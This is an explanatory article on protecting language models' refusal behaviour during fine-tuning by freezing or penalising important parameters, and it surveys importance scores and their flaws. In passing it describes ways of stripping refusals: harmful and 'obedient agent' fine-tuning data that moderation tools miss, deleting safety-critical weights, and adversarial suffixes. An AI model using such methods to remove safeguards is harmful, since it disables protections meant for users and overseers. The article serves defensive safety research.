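# Freezing parameters that matter to other behaviours as a safeguard in fine-tuning

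## Why fine-tuning damages other behaviours, and what freezing is meant to do

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network that already has general skills, on a smaller set of examples, to fit it for a particular job. A company might take a publicly released chat model and train it on a few thousand good answers to its own customers' questions. Training changes the model's parameters, the billions of stored numbers that determine its output. The model's other abilities depend on the same parameters, so training it to answer billing questions can worsen behaviours its developer did not mean to change. Much of the research on this side effect concerns the refusal of harmful requests.

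One safeguard is to identify, before training, the parameters that matter to a behaviour worth keeping (the protected behaviour) and freeze them while the rest train. The developer runs the model on examples of the protected behaviour, known as calibration data, and gives each parameter an importance score, which estimates how much changing it would alter the behaviour. A list called a mask then marks the parameters with high scores as frozen and the others as trainable. A softer variant leaves every parameter trainable but penalises changes to the important ones.

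### Forgetting

The trouble starts with what fine-tuning optimises. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write it as a search for the parameter change $\Delta\theta$ that minimises

$$\sum_i -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta),$$

where $s_i$ is the system prompt of example $i$, $u_i$ the user's message and $a_i$ the desired answer. Only the new examples appear in the sum. Two changes that fit those examples equally well therefore count as equally good, even if one of them destroys the model's refusals and the other leaves them alone.

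Researchers have known since the late 1980s that a network trained on one task and then on another can abruptly lose the ability to do the first, which they call catastrophic forgetting. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) gives a standard demonstration. A network learned to read handwritten digits with their pixels shuffled in a fixed order, then learned the same digits under a different shuffle. Its error on the first version rose as soon as training switched to the second.

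Changes to some layers cause more forgetting than changes to others. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) trained image classifiers on two tasks in sequence, then reset blocks of layers to their values from before the second task. Resetting the layers nearest the output restored much of the lost accuracy on the first task, while resetting those nearest the input restored far less. They also found that forgetting is worst when the tasks are moderately similar. There is little or none when the tasks are identical or when the network represents them completely separately.

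### Harmless data and refusals

A refusal here is a response in which the model declines a harmful request, such as one for help with fraud. Researchers usually measure failure by the attack success rate, the share of harmful test prompts that the model answers instead of refusing. To decide whether the model answered, some search the response for stock refusal phrases, and others have a second language model judge whether the response is unsafe. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, applied both methods to some 91,000 responses and found that they disagreed on about a tenth, mostly responses that contained no refusal phrase but that the judging model rated safe.

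Harmful training examples predictably weaken a model's refusals, but ordinary ones weaken them too. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open model from Meta, for one pass over Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, using Meta's recommended settings. Before fine-tuning, 0.3% of 330 harmful prompts drew a response with the worst possible harmfulness score, and afterwards 16.1% did. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share rose from 5.5% to 31.8%.

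Later studies report anything from a mild loss to a collapse, even for the same model. Three groups have trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on random samples of Alpaca or Dolly, a similar dataset: *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) and *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026).

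| Source | Training data | Test prompts | Attack success before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 100 Alpaca examples | HEx-PHI | 6.2% | 75.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | 100 Dolly examples | HEx-PHI | 6.2% | 66.9% |
| Li and colleagues | 1,000 Alpaca examples | HEx-PHI | 5.9% | 9.0% |
| Li and colleagues | 1,000 Dolly examples | HEx-PHI | 5.9% | 29.3% |
| Bach and colleagues | 3,000 Dolly examples | AdvBench | 3.2% | 9.8% |

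One laboratory used ten times as much Alpaca data as another and found far less damage. Different judging models explain some of this difference, and training settings probably explain more. Guo and colleagues updated all the parameters for five passes at a fairly high learning rate, and Qi and colleagues had already found that high learning rates and small batches make the damage worse. The same run also cut the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 68.6% to 55.0%, so it damaged the model's general ability too. When Guo and colleagues switched to LoRA, which leaves the stored weights alone and trains a small low-rank addition to them, 100 examples did no harm (2.4% attack success), but 5,000 examples raised attack success to 44.8%. The direction of the effect is well established, but any single percentage mostly reflects the training settings used.

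The lost refusals are also easy to restore. Guo and colleagues found that ten examples of refusing were enough to return attack success to zero after a 100-example fine-tuning run. This is consistent with the model still recognising harmful requests, and fine-tuning having disturbed only the last steps from recognition to refusal. If so, the part of the model that needs protecting may be fairly small.

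### Why some changes should cost little

The case for freezing rests on a piece of calculus. Let $\theta^*$ be the parameters before fine-tuning, $d$ the change that fine-tuning makes, and $L$ the loss on the protected behaviour, which for refusals is low when the model gives a high probability to refusing. For a small $d$, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

$$L(\theta^* + d) \approx L(\theta^*) + g^\top d + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^\top H d.$$

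Here $g$ is the slope of the loss at $\theta^*$, and $H$ is the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. If earlier training brought the model to a minimum of $L$, the slope there is zero and the middle term drops out. The damage is then

$$L(\theta^* + d) - L(\theta^*) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^\top H d = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_k \lambda_k\, (v_k^\top d)^2,$$

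where the $v_k$ are the eigenvectors of $H$ (a set of perpendicular directions in parameter space) and $\lambda_k$ is the curvature along each. Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, take this difference in loss as their definition of forgetting and point out that it cannot exceed half the largest curvature times the squared length of $d$.

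The effect of a parameter change on the old behaviour depends on the change's direction. Suppose the loss has curvature 100 in one direction and 0.01 in another. A move of length 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 in the steep direction and by 0.00005 in the flat one. Fine-tuning that kept to flat directions could therefore change the parameters a lot with little effect on the old behaviour.

Real networks do have many flat directions. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting via Direction-Constrained Optimization* (2020) reports measurements in which the loss rose quickly along the few steepest eigenvectors and slowly along the rest. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) derive the same quadratic form for the aligned behaviour of language models and estimate how much protection the flat directions should give. If fine-tuning pushed the parameters in a random direction,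 the fraction of the squared movement in the steep directions would be roughly their number divided by the number of parameters. With a thousand steep directions in a model of eight billion parameters, that is about one part in eight million.

Fine-tuning on Alpaca does weaken refusals, so that argument is flawed. Springer and colleagues attribute the error to two simplifications. The argument treats updates as random, though real ones are far from it, and treats the curvature as fixed, though it changes as the parameters move. Freezing is meant to address the non-random updates by blocking changes to the chosen parameters, but it does nothing about the changing curvature.

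The expansion has other weak points. Its quality depends on how accurately $H is known, how far the parameters move, and how large the higher derivatives are, according to Yin, Farajtabar and colleagues (2020) in *Optimization and Generalization of Regularization-Based Continual Learning*. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the approximation can in principle be arbitrarily bad over a non-negligible distance, but defend it because large networks tend to behave well near their minima. A chat model may also not be at a minimum of its refusal loss, because its developers trained it for helpfulness at the same time. In that case $g$ is not zero, and the slope term outweighs the curvature term for small changes. A smooth rise in loss also need not produce a smooth rise in harmful answers. Bach and colleagues build on earlier evidence that an aligned model's refusals hold within a "safety basin"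 of parameter values and collapse beyond its sharp edges.

A steep direction usually mixes many parameters, but a mask can only switch individual parameters on or off. Scoring each parameter separately treats $H$ as diagonal, which simplifies the expression for the damage to $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i H_{ii} d_i^2$. *Optimal Brain Damage* (Le Cun, Denker and Solla, 1990) made the same simplification when using second derivatives to decide which weights to delete from a network. *Second order derivatives for network pruning* observes that this was done for computational convenience.

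Freezing a parameter can in principle block the adjustment that would have kept the old behaviour intact. Suppose there are two parameters, and $H$ has diagonal entries of 1 and off-diagonal entries of −0.99. Moving both parameters together by one unit raises the loss on the old behaviour by only 0.01, because their effects nearly cancel. Freezing one and moving the other by one unit raises it by 0.5, fifty times as much. Accounting for such interactions would require the full matrix, which has about $6 \times 10^{19}$ entries for an eight-billion-parameter model, so some shortcut is unavoidable. The usual shortcut is to use only the diagonal of the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to small changes in each parameter.

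### Penalty or freeze

A penalty adds a term to the fine-tuning loss that grows as important parameters move away from their old values. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare it to a spring that is stiffer for more important parameters. Their method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), uses Fisher information to set the stiffness. When they instead penalised every parameter equally, the network kept more of its performance on the old task than with no penalty, but it could not learn the new task properly. This is the basic argument for scoring parameters by importance.

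A freeze sets the update of each chosen parameter to zero at every step, so the parameter cannot move even if moving it would greatly improve performance on the new task. A penalty lets an important parameter move if the improvement is large enough. The drawback of a freeze is that a parameter scoring just below the cut-off moves without any restraint. Parameters with small scores can also do substantial damage together. If the frozen parameters account for 90% of the total curvature, but the remaining ones have to move about three times as far to learn the new task, the quadratic estimate of the damage is roughly the same as it would be without the freeze.

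Both techniques come from continual learning, the study of networks that learn tasks in sequence, where EWC became the reference point after its journal publication in 2017. Other penalty methods with different importance scores soon followed, while methods such as PackNet reserved a separate subset of parameters for each task. A third approach, replay, mixes old examples into the new training. Qi and colleagues tried replay when they documented the loss of refusals in 2023. It helped but did not restore refusals to their original level, and they mentioned EWC-style methods as something others could test. Wei, Huang and colleagues applied importance scoring to language-model safety in 2024, in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They located safety-critical weights in Llama-2 chat models and tried freezing them. In 2025 Shen Li, Liuyi Yao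 and others proposed freezing a band of middle layers, and by 2026 Lee and colleagues were testing such freezes against an attacker who knows which layers are frozen.

### What the training data rewards

How much freezing can do depends on the fine-tuning data. If the data is harmless, the loss of refusals is a side effect, because training on answers to everyday questions doesn't reward a model for helping with fraud. Kirkpatrick and colleagues argue that a large network probably has a good solution to the new task somewhere near its solution to the old one. Freezing then only has to steer training towards such a solution.

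Harmful fine-tuning, meaning fine-tuning on data that contains harmful examples, pushes the model to stop refusing, because doing so lowers the loss. Qi and colleagues raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8% with ten harmful examples. Freezing parameters blocks some of the changes that remove refusals, but training can still remove them by changing the other parameters. Wei and colleagues found that freezing protected against only minor modifications of this kind.

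The two cases are not always easy to tell apart. Qi and colleagues also wrote ten examples with no toxic content that trained the model to adopt the identity of an "absolutely obedient agent". None of the moderation tools they tried flagged the examples, but fine-tuning on them raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 0% to 87.3%. Lee and colleagues also distinguish cases by intent, separating a customer whose data contains a few harmful examples by accident from an attacker who chooses how many to include. In either case, freezing requires the provider to control the training run, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can train without the mask.

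### Three assumptions

**The behaviour sits in parameters that a developer can find.** The best-known support comes from Wei and colleagues, who isolated about 3% of the weights, those that scored high on refusals and low on general tasks. Deleting them raised attack success from zero to over 90%, while general ability mostly survived. This shows that refusals need those weights, but not that freezing them is enough to keep refusals, since changes elsewhere can override them. Lee and colleagues cite a precedent from research on editing facts in language models, where the layer in which a fact seems to be stored turned out not to be the best one to edit.

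**Freezing relies on the same parameters staying important.** A mask computed once, before training, reflects the curvature of the loss at the starting point. *Rehearsal revealed* (2021) criticises EWC for fitting a fixed shape to the loss at a single point, because the fit can worsen with every step away from that point. Parameters left trainable because they scored low at the start may come to matter later.

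**The calibration data has to represent the whole behaviour.** Wei and colleagues scored weights on refusals of 420 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a public list, and tested the result on 100 others from the same list. Parameters that matter only for requests unlike these would get low scores and would not be frozen. Fine-tuning can also affect refusal differently for different requests. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data weakened refusal more for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other subjects. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on 1,000 random Alpaca examples lowered the attack success rate from 8.6% to 6.6% on one set of harmful prompts but raised it from 11.3% to 25.0% on another.

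## Scoring how much each parameter matters

An importance score depends on the examples chosen to represent the protected behaviour and on the formula that turns measurements of the model on those examples into one number per parameter.

### Calibration data

For refusals, a calibration example is usually a harmful request paired with a reply that declines it. Wei and colleagues had Llama-2-7B-chat write the replies, which gave them 7,220 pairs, and sampled 128 of these to compute each set of scores. They made one version with full replies, averaging 176 tokens (words or word fragments), and another that kept only the opening judgement, such as "I am sorry", averaging 49. The two versions worked about equally well for finding weights whose removal destroys refusals, which suggests that the opening words contain most of the relevant information.

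The choice of harmful requests makes more difference. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, ran several scoring methods on each of ten sets of requests, with each set covering many kinds of harm. They measured overlap as the number of parameters selected every time divided by the number selected at least once. For Llama-2-7B-chat, the overlap was 0.29 to 0.42 with SNIP and 0.57 to 0.72 with Wanda, depending on how many parameters they selected. Both scores come from research on pruning, which deletes weights to shrink a network. They conclude that current methods do not find a stable set of safety parameters. They also failed to reproduce the band of middle layers that earlier work had proposed to freeze.

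A ten-way overlap is a strict measure, though. If ten selections of equal size overlap by 0.29, the parameters common to all ten could make up 31% to 80% of each selection, depending on how often the others recur. Ten random selections of 1% of the weights would have almost nothing in common. The results therefore fit a shared core plus a sizeable remainder that depends on which examples the developer used. At an overlap of 0.29, that remainder is at least a fifth of each selection.

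A developer can instead score parameters on the new task, which requires no examples of the protected behaviour but also gives no information about it. Wang, Zhang and Zheng (2025), in *Parameter Importance-Driven Continual Learning for Foundation Models*, train only the 0.1% of parameters that score highest on the new task and freeze the rest. In a model of eight billion parameters, 0.1% is eight million, and refusals may depend on some of them. Wang, Zhang and Zheng used a programming benchmark to check their language models' retained abilities.

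### Fisher information

The diagonal Fisher information of parameter $\theta_i$ is

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(y \mid x)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right],$$

where $x$ is a calibration prompt and $y$ an output drawn from the model's own distribution. For each output the model might give, the formula takes the rate at which the output's log-probability changes with $\theta_i$ and squares it. It then averages the squares, giving likely outputs more weight. If $\theta_i$ moves by a small amount $\delta$, the model's output distribution shifts by about $\tfrac{1}{2}F_i\delta^2$, measured as Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard gauge of how far apart two distributions are.

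Kirkpatrick and colleagues chose this quantity for EWC because, near a minimum of the loss, it equals the second derivative, so it can stand in for $H_{ii}$ in the expression for damage. It is never negative, and computing it requires only first derivatives, which ordinary training software provides. The computation time is proportional to the number of parameters and the number of examples.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues also tested the scores directly, by adding random noise to the weights of a network that had learned an Atari game. Noise concentrated on parameters with low Fisher information hurt the network's play less than noise spread evenly, so the scores do carry information about importance. They then confined the noise to directions that should have no effect according to the Fisher information, but it did as much harm as the noise concentrated on low-scoring parameters. They concluded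 that their method was overconfident about which parameters are unimportant. A mask based on these scores could therefore leave important parameters unfrozen.

The interactions that the diagonal omits can also be large. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models*, trained an image generator small enough for them to compute its full Fisher matrix from 1,024 samples. The diagonal differed from the full matrix by a relative error of nearly 1.0, about the same as a matrix of zeros would. Each diagonal entry still describes the effect of moving one parameter alone, but in this model the sum of the individual scores is a poor predictor of the effect of moving many parameters together, as fine-tuning does.

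### Ways of computing it

The definition averages over every output the model could give. For a classifier with ten classes, that takes ten gradients per example. Llama-2 picks each token from a vocabulary of 32,000, so the exact calculation would take 32,000 gradients per token position. Most implementations use a shortcut, and many papers do not report which one.

One shortcut is to draw a single output from the model's own distribution and use only its gradient. The estimate is noisy but correct on average. Another is the empirical Fisher, which uses the label $y_n$ supplied with each of $N$ examples:

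$$\hat F_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y_n \mid x_n)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2.$$

Both versions of the Fisher information need one backward pass per example (the computation that yields the gradient). *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) argues that the empirical version does not in general capture second-order information. Defenders of the empirical version argue that the two should nearly agree because a well-trained model's predictions come close to the labels, but Kunstner, Balles and Hennig reply that the conditions for such agreement are unlikely to hold in practice.

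A cruder shortcut sums the gradients over a batch of examples before squaring. It is popular because standard software returns gradients already summed over the batch, but gradients of opposite sign cancel in the sum. If a parameter has gradient 1 on one example and −1 on another, squaring first gives an average of 1, while summing first gives 0, so the parameter looks irrelevant to both examples.

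*On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compares these methods within EWC. Van de Ven split MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs) into five tasks each, with two classes per task. A network learned the tasks in sequence, training for 2,000 steps on each, and van de Ven ran every configuration 30 times. The table gives the final accuracy over all five tasks at each method's best penalty strength.

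| Computation of the Fisher information | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, all examples | 99.12% | 84.91% | 972 s |
| Exact, 500 examples | 98.93% | 84.57% | 668 s |
| One sampled label per example | 99.12% | 83.77% | 817 s |
| Empirical (given label) | 99.12% | 83.28% | 817 s |
| Empirical, summed over batches of 128 | 99.11% | 83.38% | 667 s |
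| No penalty | 85.41% | 69.53% | 627 s |

On MNIST the method of calculation made no real difference. On CIFAR-10 the exact calculation gave accuracy 1.6 percentage points higher than the empirical one. With standard errors of about 0.7 points each, that gap is suggestive at best, and it is small compared with the 14 points that even the crudest version gained over no penalty. Van de Ven recommends exact calculation on fewer examples when computing time is limited. Using 500 examples added 41 seconds to training, compared with 345 seconds for the full set, and lost almost no accuracy. Fewer examples can also be used for language models, but their vocabularies are too large for the exact calculation, however few the examples.

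The batched version also worked best with a penalty strength orders of magnitude larger than the exact version did, so a setting copied from another paper can fail badly. A mask that freezes the top 5% of parameters is less affected by this problem because it depends only on the ranking of the scores, which stays the same when every score is multiplied by the same constant.

*Fishers for Free?* (2025) describes a way to get scores with even less computation. Common optimisers such as Adam already keep a running average of each parameter's squared gradient, and when suitably rescaled, this average worked in EWC as a substitute for the Fisher information. To protect refusals this way, a developer would need the averages from the training that taught the model to refuse, which a company that downloads a finished chat model seldom has.

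### Why a confident refusal can look unimportant

Consider a model with a single parameter $\theta$ and an input of 1, which refuses with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The log-probability of refusing changes with $\theta$ at the rate $1-p$, and the log-probability of complying at the rate $-p$. The Fisher information is therefore

$$F = p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

The Fisher information, $p(1-p)$, is 0.25 when the model is undecided ($p = 0.5$) and 0.0099 when it refuses with probability 0.99, about 25 times smaller. The empirical Fisher with refusal as the label, $(1-p)^2$, is also 0.25 for the undecided model but only 0.0001 for the confident one. By either measure, the parameter behind the confident refusal looks far less important than the one behind the undecided response.

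This is accurate for small changes. Lowering $\theta$ by 1 takes the confident model from 99% refusals to 97%, but the undecided one from 50% to 27%. It is less accurate for larger changes. The confident model has $\theta \approx 4.6$, and lowering it to zero cuts refusals to 50% and raises the refusal loss by 0.68. The second-order expansion, which uses the slope and curvature at the starting point, predicts a rise of only 0.15. The prediction is too low because the confident model's loss is nearly flat around its current parameters and steeper further away.

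The two versions of the Fisher differ because they count different outputs. At $p = 0.99$, about 99% of the Fisher information comes from the 1% of cases in which the model complies. Calibration data containing only refusals leaves those cases out. Sampling outputs from the model would include them, but only one or two of 128 samples would be compliant, so the estimate would be very noisy.

Real networks show the same effect. Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, derive it for the last layer of a classifier. The gradient for class $k$ in that layer is proportional to $p_k - y_k$, the predicted probability minus the label (1 for the correct class, 0 for the others), so it vanishes for every class as the prediction becomes confident and correct. *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026) reports that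 when scores were taken after training had converged, the EWC penalty was about one ten-thousandth of the main loss and had no effect. That implementation squares gradients averaged over mini-batches, so cancellation probably made the scores even smaller. The remedy was to take the scores earlier, at the tenth pass through the data, which is impossible for someone who has only the finished model.

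Differences in confidence between calibration examples can change which parameters a mask protects, even though only the ranking of the scores counts. If the model were equally confident on every example, all the scores would shrink together and the ranking would stay the same. In a mixed set, the uncertain examples dominate the average. In the one-parameter model, an undecided example contributes as much to the Fisher information as 25 confident ones, and as much to the empirical Fisher as 2,500. The mask would then mostly protect parameters involved in borderline requests. Choice of wording could distort the scores in a similar way. A model may be certain to refuse but unsure whether to open with "I'm sorry" or "I can't", and parameters that affect only that choice would still score highly.

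Liu and Chang propose reversing the sign of the model's raw output scores, called logits, while computing the Fisher information. In the one-parameter model, this raises the confident parameter's score from 0.0001 to 0.98, so confident behaviour now ranks above undecided behaviour. They report clear improvements over ordinary EWC on image classification and on training models to follow instructions about images. But the new score no longer estimates the curvature at the current parameters, so the mathematical justification for the penalty does not apply to it.

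### Scores from the training path and from the output

Synaptic intelligence measures importance while the network is learning the behaviour. Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, give each parameter credit for its share of the fall in the loss:

$$\omega_i = -\int g_i(t)\,\theta_i'(t)\,dt, \qquad \Omega_i = \frac{\omega_i}{\Delta_i^2 + \xi}.$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss, $\theta_i'$ the speed at which the parameter moves, $\Delta_i$ the total distance it moved and $\xi$ a small constant that prevents division by zero. The method adds very little overhead, since training already computes the gradients and the method only keeps a running sum.

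Because this score covers the whole training path, it is less affected when the loss is flat at the end point. Suppose training moved the one-parameter model from $\theta = 0$ to 4.6. The loss fell by 0.68 over a squared distance of 21, so the score is 0.032. If $\theta$ returned to zero, a penalty of $\Omega\,(\theta-4.6)^2$ would add 0.68, which is exactly how much the loss would rise, whereas the EWC penalty $\tfrac{1}{2}F\,(\theta-4.6)^2$ would add only 0.10.

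Noise in the gradients usually inflates the scores, as Zenke and colleagues acknowledge. A more serious limitation for chat models is that the scores must be calculated during the original training. Even a developer who controls that training may get misleading scores if it starts from a pretrained network. In *Memory Aware Synapses*, Aljundi, Babiloni and colleagues (2017) point out that a network can rely heavily on a pretrained weight that barely changes in later training, and that such a weight would score too low.

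Their own method works on a finished network. It measures how sensitive the output $f(x)$ is to each parameter:

$$\Omega_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left\lVert \frac{\partial f(x_n)}{\partial \theta_i} \right\rVert.$$

Computing this directly takes a backward pass for every component of the output, so Aljundi and colleagues usually use the derivative of the output's squared length instead, which takes one pass per example. The method needs no labels, so a provider could run it on requests from real users. Parameters that affect the responses to common kinds of request would then score highest. The method also avoids the vanishing gradients, because the output, unlike the loss, does not flatten out when the model is right.

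It can also make the opposite error and protect parameters that hardly matter. Liu and Chang give the example of a classifier that assigns a large negative logit to one wrong class. The class has almost no chance of being chosen, and changing its logit slightly would make no difference, but the weights that produce the logit get some of the highest scores. The problem could be worse in a language model, which produces tens of thousands of logits at every step, nearly all for tokens it will not use.

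These methods may often select similar parameters. *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning* (Benzing, 2020) found that synaptic intelligence and memory aware synapses both approximate the square root of the Fisher information, though synaptic intelligence does so only because of a bias in its estimate. Taking a square root preserves the ranking, so to the extent that the approximation holds, all three scores produce the same mask. They would still produce different penalties, because a hundredfold difference in Fisher information becomes a tenfold difference in penalty strength after taking the square root.

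### Scores borrowed from pruning

Much of the work on refusals uses scores designed for pruning, because they take little compute and already work on large language models. These scores estimate the effect of setting a weight to zero.

Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, imagine a gate on each weight, a multiplier equal to 1 when the weight is present and 0 when it is absent. They take the derivative of the loss with respect to the gate at 1, which works out as the weight times its gradient. One forward and one backward pass over a batch of examples gives the scores for all weights at once. Wei and colleagues apply the idea to a prompt and reply with loss $\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log p(\text{reply} \mid \text{prompt})$:

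$$I(W_{ij}) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\,W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial W_{ij}}\right|.$$

Each parameter's score averages the absolute values of its effects on individual examples, so positive and negative effects do not cancel. This requires a separate gradient for each of the 128 examples, but a typical pruning experiment on the 7B model, scoring included, took only about 0.2 hours on one A100 graphics processor.

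Wanda does without gradients. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, score the weight that connects input $j$ to output $i$ of a layer as

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert X_j\rVert_2,$$

where $\lVert X_j\rVert_2$ is the overall size of input $j$ across the calibration tokens. A small weight on a very active input can change the layer's output more than a large weight on a quiet one, and in large language models a few inputs are around 100 times bigger than the rest. The calculation takes a single forward pass over the examples, 128 text sequences in the original work. Sun and colleagues rank weights only against others that feed the same output, which worked better for language models than ranking across a whole layer. When Wei and colleagues use Wanda for refusals, they count only the activity during the reply, not during the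 prompt.

Wanda uses the calibration data only to measure the size of each input, and its formula has no term for refusal. Switching from harmful to harmless requests can therefore change the ranking only by changing the sizes of those inputs. This probably partly explains why Wanda's selections overlapped so much more than SNIP's across the ten datasets. High overlap shows that a score is stable, but a score based on weight size alone would select the same weights for every dataset without measuring their effect on refusals.

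The table gives the scores for the one-parameter model, with refusal as the label. The output sensitivity score is the squared-length version, with $\theta$ as the model's output.

| | Refuses with probability 0.99 | Refuses with probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the parameter | 4.6 | 0 |
| Fisher information | 0.0099 | 0.25 |
| Empirical Fisher | 0.0001 | 0.25 |
| Output sensitivity (memory aware synapses) | 9.2 | 0 |
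| SNIP | 0.046 | 0 |
| Wanda | 4.6 | 0 |
| Actual rise in refusal loss if the parameter is set to zero | 0.68 | 0 |
| Actual rise in refusal loss if the parameter falls by 1 | 0.017 | 0.62 |

The pruning scores rank the two cases correctly for deletion but wrongly for a small change, and the Fisher scores do the reverse. SNIP also underestimates the damage from deletion as 0.046 instead of 0.68, because it assumes the slope stays constant as the parameter goes from its current value to zero.

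### Separating refusal from general ability

A model has to read a request and write a reply in order to refuse it, so weights needed for language in general also score highly when importance is measured on refusals. When Wei and colleagues deleted the weights with the highest safety scores from Llama-2-7B-chat, refusals disappeared, but average accuracy on six general tests also fell from 58% to about 35%. Random guessing would score roughly 38% on those tests, which have two to four options per question, so the deletion had ruined the model's general abilities as well as its refusals.

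To isolate weights specific to refusal, they also scored every weight on ordinary instructions from Alpaca, with safety-related examples filtered out. Within each row of a weight matrix, let $S^s(q)$ be the top $q$% of weights by safety score and $S^u(p)$ the top $p$% by general usefulness. The set difference

$$S(p,q) = S^s(q) - S^u(p)$$

keeps the weights that rank high for safety but not for usefulness. With both thresholds at 5%, it contained 2.41% of the weights, so roughly half of the top safety weights were also top general weights. The overlap was smaller in the feed-forward layers than in the attention layers, which pass information between tokens.

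Wei and colleagues then set the selected weights to zero and put 100 harmful requests to the model. They also tried two attacks, one that adds a specially optimised string of characters to the request and one that samples five replies and succeeds if any of them is harmful. These are some of their results for the 7B model:

| Thresholds ($p$, $q$) | Weights removed | Attack success, plain request | With added string | With repeated sampling | General accuracy |
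|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.63% | 10% | 97% | 86% | 54% |
| 7, 3 | 0.86% | 6% | 97% | 89% | 58% |
| 5, 5 | 2.41% | 92% | 97% | 95% | 51% |
| 9, 8 | 2.99% | 87% | 98% | 93% | 52% |

With less than 1% of the weights removed, the model still refused most plain requests but had almost no resistance to the attacks. Removing between 2% and 3% was enough to destroy its refusals of plain requests as well. In the 13B model, removing 1.72% led to 96% attack success on plain requests.

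The separation is less clean than it appears from these figures. Accuracy fell from 58% to 51%, and since guessing would score about 38%, the model lost about a third of its margin over chance. Wei and colleagues also searched a wide range of thresholds and reported the best combinations. They counted an attack as successful whenever the reply lacked a stock refusal phrase, so garbled text would count as a success. Accuracy above 50% makes widespread garbling unlikely, but some of the 92% counted as successes may be useless replies.

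Other comparisons support the ranking. Deleting a random 10% of weights lowered general accuracy to below 50% and noticeably weakened refusals. When Wei and colleagues deleted the weights with the lowest safety scores, the 7B model still refused nearly all plain harmful requests with up to 55% of its weights deleted. The scores also beat a common alternative, which trains a simple classifier on each attention head's activity to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. About half of the 1,024 heads allowed better than 95% accuracy, but deleting the most accurate heads removed fewer refusals than deleting the set difference did, for the same loss of general ability. Many parts of the model carry information about harmfulness without being responsible for refusing.

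Subtracting general weights from safety weights is useful for studying what is unique to refusal, but it is a doubtful way to choose what to freeze. The shared weights it removes also matter to refusal, and they would stay trainable. Freezing them too protects more of what refusal depends on but leaves less of the model free to learn. Subtraction also makes the selection less stable. In Li, Su and colleagues' comparison, which used SNIP scores, removing the top 2% of general weights from the top 1% of safety weights reduced the ten-way overlap from 0.29 to 0.18.

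### Why removal is a poor guide to freezing

The weights that matter most in pruning are not necessarily the ones to freeze, because deletion sets a weight to zero, while fine-tuning usually changes it by a small amount in whatever direction suits the new data. Lee, Ajanthan and Torr warn against confusing their pruning score, SNIP, with the ordinary gradient, which measures the effect of adding to a weight. A weight close to zero gets a low SNIP score however steeply the loss changes around it, so a mask based on SNIP may leave it trainable even though a small change to it would do a lot of damage.

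Even a perfect measure of deletion damage would show only that refusal depends on a weight, not that freezing the weight would preserve refusal. Suppose an early layer detects harmful intent with strength 3, a later weight of 2 multiplies the signal to 6, and the model refuses when the result is above 5. Deleting the later weight stops the refusal, so that weight scores as critical. If we freeze it and fine-tune the rest, training might weaken the early signal from 3 to 2. The result would then be 4 and the model would comply, even though the frozen weight has not changed. Training could also leave the signal alone and raise the threshold, or add a new connection that subtracts 2. Wei and colleagues suspected that something similar happened in their own freezing test.

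A more relevant experiment would test the damage that fine-tuning does. A researcher could fine-tune the model without a mask, reset only the high-scoring weights to their old values and check whether refusals return, much as Ramasesh and colleagues did with whole layers of image classifiers. If refusals stayed broken, the changes responsible would not be confined to the high-scoring weights. If refusals returned, freezing would be more promising but still unproven, because training with those weights frozen may change other weights in ways that also break refusals.

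## Turning scores into limits on change

After scoring every parameter's importance, a developer still has to decide how strictly to limit changes, from a mild penalty to a complete freeze. They also have to decide whether to limit single weights, whole neurons or layers, or combinations of weights that move together.

### The EWC penalty

For EWC, Kirkpatrick and colleagues minimise

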